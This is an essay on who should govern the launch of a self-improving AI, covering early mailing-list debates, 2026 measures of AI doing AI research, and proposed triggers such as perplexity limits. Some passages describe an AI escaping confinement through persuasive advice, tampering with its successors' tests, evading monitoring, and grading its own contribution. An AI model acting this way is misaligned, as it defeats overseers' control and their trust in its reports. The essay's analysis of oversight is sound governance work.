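# Who should govern the launch of a self-improving AI: how overseers could be chosen, justified and obeyed

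## The question and the people who first asked it

Some researchers expect that an AI system will one day be able to redesign itself, and that the redesigned system will then do the same, a process they call recursive self-improvement. A system that began at roughly human ability might end up far beyond it. The launch is the act, or series of acts, that lets this process run past the point where people can reliably reverse it. Governing the launch involves settling who may decide on it, what entitles them to decide, and how they could enforce the decision. A handful of people argued about this on mailing lists and personal web pages between 2001 and 2006, when no machine was close to having such abilities, and the terms of their argument are still useful.

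### The intelligence explosion

The idea is older than the mailing lists. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

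Six years later Good (1965) set the argument out properly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was not pessimistic about this. A collection of quotations from him includes the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

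The argument leaves open how much better the machines would get, and how fast. If each generation designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, ability grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gains run 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, ability levels off about 21 percent above where it began, which is too little to call an explosion. In an essay on the morality of AI, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) admitted that nobody can estimate the exponent of the growth curve in advance, and that self-modification may run into unforeseen limits. He still thought a runaway plausible enough to make the morality of such machines urgent.

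In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", the name still used for it. He described it as a point past which the old models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's paper already describes much of what makes a launch hard to govern. He expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers involved, who would believe they were just tweaking some parameters. He also thought prohibition hopeless, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument depends on rivalry, so it is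 strongest against a ban by one country. Vinge went further, claiming with little argument that progress would continue even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it. Yet he wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the conditions under which the runaway starts, though, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

### An institute, a mailing list and three positions

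Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring about Vinge's event. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a nonprofit organisation to fund the work, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000. The plan was to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less clever than a person but can redesign itself, then use its added intelligence to do so again. Yudkowsky wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise give people the means to wipe themselves out.

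The nearest thing to a seed AI that anyone had built was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could rewrite one another. Yudkowsky (2001) explains in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that many of the rewritten rules produced errors and Eurisko discarded them. That nearly book-length document was the Institute's account of how to design an AI that would benefit people and keep that goal as it grew.

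Yudkowsky also had an email list, SL4, where people who took the Singularity seriously argued about it. Some threads were technical, and others touched on politics. In one discussion, about testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee, people working toward the Singularity resisted regulation as interference with their research, according to Bill Hibbard. Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted an attack on the Institute's whole approach on 9 May 2003, and Yudkowsky answered within a day.

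Yudkowsky (2003) put his trust in good design. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he argued that few people want to destroy the world and the danger is that somebody will do it by accident, with a machine they do not understand. He expected Congress or a review board to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to its members, so he preferred to rely on the tendency of the brightest researchers to have the most advanced projects.

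Hibbard wanted democratic regulation. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, predicted that the corporations and governments that own the most powerful AIs will choose those AIs' values, and will choose profit or military power. Only a strong public movement, driving regulation and an agency to enforce it, could make them protect everyone else. (Yudkowsky challenged him to name "one specific regulation" in enforceable detail, a challenge that Hibbard (2003) quotes in the same thread, and Hibbard went on to draft one.)

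In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) saw two serious options. People could let an AI with benevolent principles modify itself into a superintelligence, while carefully studying and managing the dangers, or they could build a stable AI ruler to stop anyone from creating something so advanced. He leaned toward the first, but thought that understanding the risks of either would take much more research, mostly on AIs that were still primitive but well ahead of any that existed then. The essay also discusses a "steward" for the Singularity.

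Yudkowsky and Goertzel both hoped to build a seed AI themselves, Goertzel with a system called Novamente. For them, the question of who decides was partly about their own future conduct, which is relevant to their arguments that outsiders would decide badly. Yudkowsky's view developed, and in 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. His proposal included a Last Judge, who could only say yes or no to the launch. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought this an improvement but complained that it still discounted the politics that come before the Singularity.

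### How fast, and with how much warning

The three disagreed about politics partly because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. In a hard takeoff, a system goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours to months. In a soft takeoff, this takes years or decades. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff and wrote of days or hours. In a later message in the thread, Hibbard (2003) expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity proper. He thought engineers would keep meeting difficult problems, and that sound judgement comes from experience, which even a fast learner has to accumulate. The same message quotes Goertzel, who considered the speed of takeoff the key to the whole argument. He thought government regulation and careful peer review had a place in a soft takeoff, while much of what the Institute was saying had more to do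 with a hard one. He forecast a "semi-hard" takeoff himself, and did not find that reassuring.

A technical disagreement lay behind the forecasts. Goertzel (2002) argued in *Seed AI*, an SL4 thread from that June, that rewriting code intelligently is harder than mastering human language, so a machine would understand human knowledge long before it could drastically improve itself. Yudkowsky expected the reverse, writing that a program "lives right next to source code" and very far from human language. The order matters to anyone who has to approve a launch, because examiners could talk at length with the machine Goertzel expected before it was able to remake itself, while the one Yudkowsky expected might gain that dangerous ability when it could hardly explain what it was doing.

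Hibbard conceded too much when he granted that a fast enough takeoff would make regulation pointless because the public and the government would have no time to act once they realised what was happening. Speed rules out a response during the takeoff, but a rule made years earlier could still forbid anyone to start one without permission. The faster the takeoff, the more important it is to have such a rule already. The main problem for this kind of rule is Vinge's surprised researcher, who cannot ask permission for something she does not expect to happen.

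### Why the decision seemed unlike others

Hibbard compared the rules he wanted to those for cars, household chemicals and pollution. The comparison is fair as a point about restraining powerful organisations, but it is weaker on correcting mistakes. A carmaker can recall a faulty model, and a regulator can tighten a rule after the first injuries. If Yudkowsky and Vinge were right, the first serious error with a self-improving AI might be impossible to correct. Yudkowsky's advice in 2001 was to assume that people cannot forcibly constrain an AI that has outgrown them. He thought any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence, or believing something false, might work for a while and would then fail completely. Vinge thought much the same about locking the machine up. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think of "helpful advice"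 that would also set it free.

The effects would also reach people who were not the builders' customers. Yudkowsky thought a likely outcome was what he called the Sysop Scenario, in which a Friendly AI becomes, in effect, the operating system of the solar system. It would offer every living person a choice between staying on Earth and uploading (moving their mind into a computer) with a six-billionth share of the solar system. He presented this as personal opinion, but it illustrates the difficulty even for readers who find it unlikely. Even if everything went well, six billion people would find themselves living under an arrangement that almost none of them had heard of.

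Very few people might make the choice. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed that the Institute start with one or two full-time developers and, once it found a major sponsor, grow to a couple of dozen staff, including publicity people. Yudkowsky listed "no interference from politicians" among the conditions for the easiest path, and wanted supporters to be ready to evade regulations on AI development if they could not defeat them. Hibbard doubted that such a small group would matter much in the end. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, never on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks, so wealthy organisations would own them. But the boards of directors of those organisations would also be small groups compared with the world's population.

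Yudkowsky's own answer was that it should not matter who builds the AI. When Eugen Leitl told him on another mailing list that a seed AI most assuredly belongs to whoever makes it, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that helping to cause something is different from "setting a personal stamp on it", and that the result could be exactly the same whichever competent group did the work. Because this argument assumes the builders are competent, it offers some reassurance to people who fear selfish builders but none to those who fear incompetent ones.

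### Three questions about guardians

A guardian is a person or group with the power to permit or forbid a launch. A lone programmer, a president or a committee is a guardian if nobody can overrule them. An oversight body is an institution that acts as guardian, with members, rules and legal powers. People who argue about guardians tend to conflate three questions: who selects the guardians, what gives them the right to decide for everybody else, and what makes anyone obey them.

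Suppose nine people of exceptional judgement meet every month to consider whether a company may launch its AI. They read everything, argue well and correctly decide that it may not. The company launches anyway. It has never heard of the nine, and nobody appointed them or agreed to be bound by them. Their wisdom solves none of these problems. If a national parliament appointed them by a fair vote, that would settle how they were chosen, but people in other countries would have had no say, and a company abroad could still ignore the verdict. If the nine had a private army instead, the company would obey, but they would have no more right to decide than before.

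The quarrel of 2003 is easier to follow if we separate the question of who would decide well from the question of who is entitled to decide. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in late May that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that democracy does not confer infallibility. His concern was whether Congress would decide well. Samantha Atkins (2003), another member of the list, had made a similar point about voters, saying that most of them could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard heard contempt for ordinary people in this, and answered that movements which claim to serve humanity while despising it bring misery once they get power. His concern was who is entitled to decide, and what happens to everyone else when the wrong people do. Both sides could be right, because a legislature with the best claim to decide can still decide badly, and a brilliant programmer can decide well without any claim. Somebody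 who accepts neither of them may also launch first, as Vinge had warned ten years earlier.

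## What counts as a launch

A guardian can't permit or forbid a launch until someone has defined it. Early writers mostly pictured a single moment, when programmers have finished a seed AI and examined it as well as they can, and either start it or leave it off. Yudkowsky's Last Judge fits this picture, since the judge answers one question and a yes sets the AI irrevocably in motion. In this picture, a guardian can act usefully only before the AI starts.

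This assumes that the AI does not significantly improve itself before launch, and that soon afterwards people can no longer stop it. Vinge had already doubted that anyone would recognise the moment of launch, using the images of an avalanche and a researcher tweaking parameters. If takeoff is slow enough, there may be no such moment.

### Goertzel, Hibbard and the speed of takeoff

In May 2003, Goertzel thought regulation and peer review were relevant mainly to a soft takeoff. This makes sense because a takeoff lasting ten years would give inspectors dozens of intermediate systems to examine, and they could correct a bad rule after seeing it fail on a weak system. If the takeoff lasted only a weekend, they would have to rely on whatever arrangements they had made beforehand.

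Hibbard expected the rise of intelligent machines to take years or decades, and thought the public would notice in time. Somebody might hide the first ones, but probably not for long, because a rich and open society has plenty of whistle-blowers. He expected voters, already familiar with the dangers from science fiction, to become frightened and politicians to act. Until then he wanted to leave researchers alone, because he thought regulating experiments that came nowhere near real intelligence would do more harm than good.

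Hibbard's trigger was a breakthrough, but he did not explain how anyone would recognise it. He objected to the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to prohibit AI, arguing that it would be politically hard to pick the right point to stop a technology that keeps creating wealth. A regulator who means to step in somewhere along a twenty-year rise has the same problem, because somebody will be making money at every point. A soft takeoff would give the guardian plenty of time but no obvious point at which to step in, while in a hard takeoff that point would be clear but there would be almost no time to act.

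### How much AI research AI does in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building its successors, but nobody had launched anything in the sense that early writers meant. The available figures measure different things.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Kwa argues in an analysis of that figure that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research progress. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and the other half goes no faster, even instant coding would only double the pace of research.

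Anthropic later tried to measure the research itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the computing power goes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. The grades may be biased because Claude was assessing its own contribution, and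 the percentage doesn't distinguish decisive research from tedious work.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company figure reported by Fortune (2026). This ratio measures how much labour the company gets from its agents, but an agent can work all day without making progress. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

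The best evidence on results comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is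 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it may not carry over to messier work.

Anthropic has set thresholds for automated research, but people who have studied the company closely disagree about whether it has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. A guardian who relied on these thresholds would still have been arguing in the autumn about whether the July models had crossed them.

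None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". But if a lab gets there by automating a little more each month, there may never be a distinct launch, so somebody has to choose the point at which going further requires approval.

### Where to draw the line

One option is a capability test, under which the lab needs approval once a model can, say, finish a week-long research project unaided. Until the model is released, only the lab and whoever it lets in can run the test. The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks to do with running trained models, according to *AI agents ace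 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A lab that dislikes the result can choose other tasks, or make little effort to bring out the model's best work. The abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the test comes in time only if the lab runs it before using the model to develop the next one.

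Defining a launch by the share of research done without people comes closer to what the early writers feared. But only the lab can see who did what, and it may not see this very well. When Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) replied that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. The share is also easy to game. An engineer who approves forty experiments without reading them keeps all forty from being counted as "fully autonomous". The timing depends on the threshold chosen. METR warned that research could speed up substantially well before full automation, so a trigger set at 100 percent would probably fire too late, while one set at a quarter or a half would fire early.

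A compute threshold, a quantity of computing power or computation above which a rule applies, is the easiest test for outsiders to check. Chips fill buildings and draw electricity, chipmakers and cloud companies know who buys them, and the lab knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. But the size of a training run is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text), while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. If AI researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, their lab can launch while well below the threshold.

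Labs can also relabel their computing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and they try to define that use so that companies can't escape the limit by reframing their work. They note that the simplest robust definition counts everything an AI company does. They reject it because it would leave no exempt computing for safety research, but they would still rather catch harmless work than miss dangerous work.

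A measured rate of progress has the advantage that it tests directly for an explosion. But measuring a rate takes a series of models, so this trigger fires late, and the result depends on the analyst's choices. METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the old rate. Other analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A rule that required approval at 1.5 could have been triggered or not depending on whose models were included. A lab could also lower the public figure just by not releasing its best models.

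The rate can also rise for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so its "twice as fast" is relative to a pace that already includes most of that jump. Multiplying the two increases gives more than three times the pace of 2022 and 2023, though this is a loose estimate because they measure different sets of models. If a rule compared each year only with the year before and set its trigger at double the pace, a lab could speed up by 50% every year without ever reaching it.

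### The perplexity limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that depends on the quality of a model's pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should track and compare perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to the word fragment that comes next, it scores −log p, and the model's loss is the average of these scores over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

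OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects the next set of abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

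A loss threshold is useful as a trigger because a lab can monitor loss during training and stop before reaching the limit. Loss also reflects efficiency gains, which a compute threshold misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Loss can even rank models in the wrong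 order. In the figures that oaoage collects in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's own curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Kaplan's other objections are that a lab can shift its model's perplexity score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a cap on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already published an example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A hypothetical model is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible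 score. An auditor would catch this trick, but there are subtler ones, and reasonable people might disagree about whether they count as tricks.

Each lab tests on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared across labs, not the numbers. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by making a shared test. They worry more that labs held at a limit would keep discovering better training methods, so that once the limit was lifted or broken, the next model could jump most of the way back to the old trend. A guardian that approves a launch after a long wait may therefore release a much larger step than the one it was first asked to judge.

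Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the limit, and they treat its omission of reinforcement learning as a gap for other rules to fill. This seems right but incomplete, because they also find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build still smarter AIs despite the limit. If so, a lab could pass the point of no return without reaching the limit, and Kaplan's worry that a limit would steer labs down this path becomes the strongest of the three. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

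### A lab that automates four points a month

Suppose AI leads 26 percent of a lab's research in month 0, and the share rises by four percentage points every month. (Anthropic's share rose about that fast on average between February and August 2026.) AI would lead half the research in month 6 and all of it in month 19. Suppose also that AI-led work takes a tenth of the time it would take people, while the rest goes at the old pace. If s is the share that AI leads, research runs at 1/(1 − 0.9s) times its original speed.

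Applying the triggers requires some further assumptions, all invented for the example. The lab finishes a new model every four months and tests each one when it is ready. Its largest training run doubles in size every six months. Its loss starts at 0.76 and falls by 0.005 a month. A model can pass the capability test once AI can lead 60 percent of the research.

| Trigger | Approval required when | Month | Share of research AI leads |
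|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research | AI leads half | 6 | 50% |
| Rate of progress | research averages twice the original speed over six months | 10 | 66% |
| Capability test | a new model passes | 12 | 74% |
| Perplexity limit | loss reaches 0.70 | 12 | 74% |
| Compute threshold | a training run is ten times as large as in month 0 | 20 | 100% |

The lab's research reaches double speed in month 8, but the six-month average doesn't show it until month 10. The month 8 model narrowly fails the capability test, so nobody finds out that the lab has passed the mark until the next model arrives in month 12. If the lab holds its loss at 0.71 and puts its effort into reinforcement learning, the perplexity limit never triggers. The compute threshold triggers a month after AI has taken over the research. It could have triggered in month 1 if the lab had planned an enormous run then, because it doesn't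 depend on who is doing the work.

Although the share rises steadily, the lab's speed rises by more each month. Four more percentage points take the lab from 1.3 to about 1.4 times its original speed in month 1, but from 6.5 to 8.5 times in month 18. The guardian's time to think therefore shrinks fastest at the end. The example probably understates the pace, since it ignores the likelihood that faster research would speed up the automation itself. Mowshowitz reproduces Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which Claude is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027. Starting from August 2026, the lab in the example would get there in March 2028.

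Which of these triggers fires in time depends on when the point of no return comes, which nobody knows. If it comes in month 16, every trigger except the compute threshold gives some warning, provided the lab doesn't dodge the perplexity limit. If it comes in month 9, perhaps because an AI that leads most of the research can already tamper with the tests its successors must pass, only the trigger based on the AI's share of research fires early enough, and outsiders would find that one the hardest to check.

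Overseers could avoid having to pick one month as the launch. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, propose that a person must sign off every time a lab creates a successor model or promotes one to do the research. In the example, this would require approval in months 4, 8, 12 and 16, whatever the tests and indexes show. A lab might try to avoid these reviews by updating one model continuously and never calling the result a successor. The proposal partly covers this, because it also requires a written case and human approval before the AI changes the training process or the evaluations used to judge the next model. The drawback is that reviewers would have to examine many systems that turn out to be harmless, and after approving three they may not look very hard at the fourth. But the proposal suits a gradual takeoff better than a single yes or no, because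 each approval covers only one more generation.

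## Whether the builders may decide for themselves

The human approvals that Ginns and colleagues want for each new model could come from the lab's own staff. They know the system better than any outsider, and the decision is already theirs unless the law requires otherwise. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that leaving it with them was safer than giving it to anyone else likely to get it.

### The argument from competence

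Yudkowsky made the case in a few pages of *Creating Friendly AI*. It has three premises:

1. The most advanced AI project will have the ablest researchers.
2. The ablest researchers are the likeliest to make an AI safe.
3. Outsiders who overruled them would understand the problem less well and do worse.

Hibbard reported Yudkowsky as saying that regulation is "unnecessary", but that word is Hibbard's. Yudkowsky said that the best researchers tend to take the lead. He called this tendency the "existing force" in favour of safety, and thought outside control would weaken it. Someone could agree that it would and still think the force too weak to rely on.

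Yudkowsky expected the ablest people to be in front because the intelligence needed to build an AI starts far above any human level and falls as computing power grows, so the ablest project is the first to have enough. But he also saw that more computing power makes an AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. Eventually, people who are nowhere near clever enough to make an AI safe will be able to build one anyway. With vast amounts of computing power, he thought, "any good hacker" might manage it. By his own account, then, the argument from competence holds only for a limited time.

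The journalist Kelsey Piper writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that pretraining a new, much larger model could plausibly cost a billion dollars. Able researchers go where the computers are, so the leading labs may well have the ablest staff. But this is partly because those labs were rich, and a lab's skill at raising money is little evidence that it is careful.

A lab can also get ahead by skipping the safety work. Suppose the better of two labs needs 24 months to build its AI and another 6 to make it safe, while the weaker one needs 27 months, does nothing about safety, and so launches first. Yudkowsky answered that safety would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. In that case the better lab needs no more than 2.4 extra months and wins by at least about two and a half weeks. So the first premise depends on an estimate of how much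 work safety takes, which Yudkowsky offered as a prediction of his own theory.

The second premise combines abilities that Yudkowsky listed separately: the intelligence needed to build an AI, to invent a theory of how to make it safe, and to accept that safety work is necessary at all. A person could have a great deal of the first and very little of the last. By 2004 he seems to have thought this was the usual case, and to have been far from trusting whichever project happened to lead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he says he will worry about terrorists writing AIs once he has finished worrying about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" with millions in venture capital. He knew of no more than one project with enough moral caution, and he said that only the Singularity Institute had even tried to allow for its programmers being wrong about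 morality.

Yudkowsky conceded that an outside review board could do some good even if it understood safety less well than the average researcher, as long as one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But he worried about the board's effect on all the other projects. In an invented example, five labs are going to launch, and a single failure is fatal. Four of them each have a 90 percent chance of launching safely and the fifth has a 40 percent chance, so the chance that all five succeed is about 26 percent. If a board makes every lab use a method that works 70 percent of the time, that chance falls to about 17 percent, even though the worst lab has improved. If the board only stops the fifth lab and leaves the rest alone, the chance that all the launches succeed rises to about 66 percent.

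Yudkowsky asked why a committee that couldn't solve the problem of AI would be able to solve the problem of Friendliness. This is a good argument against a board that tells researchers how to build an AI. It is much weaker against a board that can only refuse permission, provided the board can tell which lab is the bad one. Such a board might not have to solve Friendliness, since people can often recognise bad work that they could not have improved.

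A newer difficulty with the argument is that the able people may stop doing the work. Piper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AIs run the experiments and write the reports, while people read the reports and try to check that the AIs are still on task. She points out that there isn't enough human attention to monitor as many AIs as the companies hope to employ. If that is right, the lab's staff will know less and less about the system they are launching, and their advantage over an outside examiner will shrink.

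### Choosing the goals and choosing to launch

Yudkowsky wrote that, in choosing everyone's future, programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, they would leave the choice of the AI's goals to humanity as a whole.

He supported this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligence, and are clever, cautious and afraid of ruining the future. Telling them to adopt our values would be useless, because they would refuse. We could advise them not to trust their present opinions, to have the AI work out what they would think if they knew more, and to include everybody else in the calculation. They would give us the same advice for the same reasons, so we should follow it too. The argument works on people who already fear that they may be wrong, but it does not restrain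 a builder who has no such fear or who wants to own the world.

Even a builder who follows the advice keeps some influence. Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the programmers also choose the method by which the AI works out what people want. Nate Soares, of the same institute, repeats the advice in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thinks a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe, but should then leave the question of what the future should be like to some process that allows for moral growth. A reader objected in the comments that no such process is neutral, because there are many ways to let values develop and whoever picks one relies on their own values to do it. This seems correct, though choosing a process gives the builder much less influence than writing their own opinions into the machine.

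The bigger gap is that all of this concerns the AI's goals, not the decision to launch it. Suppose a team has an AI that will faithfully serve humanity if it works, but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if launched now. Five more years of testing would cut the risk to 5 percent. People who are dying today might want the team to go ahead, while people with small children might want it to wait. Giving everyone an equal say in the AI's goals doesn't settle which group the team should listen to. The AI might be able to work out what humanity would have wanted, but the team would have to run it, at least in part, to find out. Yudkowsky's plan leaves the launch entirely to the programmers, who decide when they have checked enough and would appoint the Last Judge if there is one.

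Soares defends this as a matter of necessity. Ideally a competent worldwide collaboration would be in charge, but there isn't one, so preventing the catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". We excuse people who act without permission in an emergency, such as a passer-by who breaks down a door to get someone out of a fire. But we expect the fire to be real and the passer-by not to have started it. A lab that launches because its rivals are about to has helped create the danger it is responding to, since the rivals are hurrying for the same reason. Necessity might still excuse the launch, but it wouldn't excuse the lab for joining the race.

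Soares also thinks that people able to solve the technical problem would tend to want to share the power it brings. As far as he knows, all serious researchers on the problem are trying to avoid imposing their own values. That may be true, but those researchers may not be the people who order the launch.

### Owners and states

That was Hibbard's objection in 2003. He also argued that history shows "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals", but this is slightly off the point, because Yudkowsky was relying on the researchers' ability more than on their intentions. Hibbard's point about ownership is stronger. He accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But he thought they would publish the ideas, sell them, or produce them as employees, and that in each case a wealthy organisation would end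 up with them. He added that the Institute's guidelines left the programmers to decide what words like "valid" and "good" meant, so an owner could define them however it liked. If he was right, it hardly matters whether the ablest researchers are also the safest, because they would not be making the decisions.

The owner might not get to decide either. In 2005 Hibbard doubted that the Institute could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the Defense Department to a true AI. He wrote that even if it did, the American government would take over the project, perhaps after offering the staff a chance to cooperate, and would threaten them with prison if they carried on or talked about it. He said this was "exactly what happened" to George Davida.

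*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts the case of Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. The university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a letter warning that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The letter included no reason, no end date and no information about whether he could appeal.

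This supports Hibbard's claim about the threat of prison but not his claim about the takeover. The order restricted what Davida could disclose, and Wallerstein mentions no seizure of his work. According to the standard form, an order did not mean the government "has adopted or contemplates adoption of" the invention. A copy survives with a letter from Bremer (1978), a patent lawyer for the foundation that handled the university's patents. The letter doesn't name Davida, but the university and the dates match his case.

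The Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978, about two months after imposing it, after a public uproar over Davida's case and a similar one in Seattle. Bremer wrote that the foundation had not used the formal procedure for challenging the order, and that the university's administration had apparently got it lifted by other means. Private inventors also rarely received such orders. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), the Patent Office received 107,409 applications in the 1979 fiscal year and issued 243 secrecy orders. Two hundred of those covered applications that already bore security markings. The other 43 amount to about one order for every 2,500 applications.

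The government then tried persuasion. A group of academics and officials proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the National Security Agency before publication. Davida was the group's only dissenter, partly because he thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the agency had looked at about 46 papers and objected to two, both of which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through.

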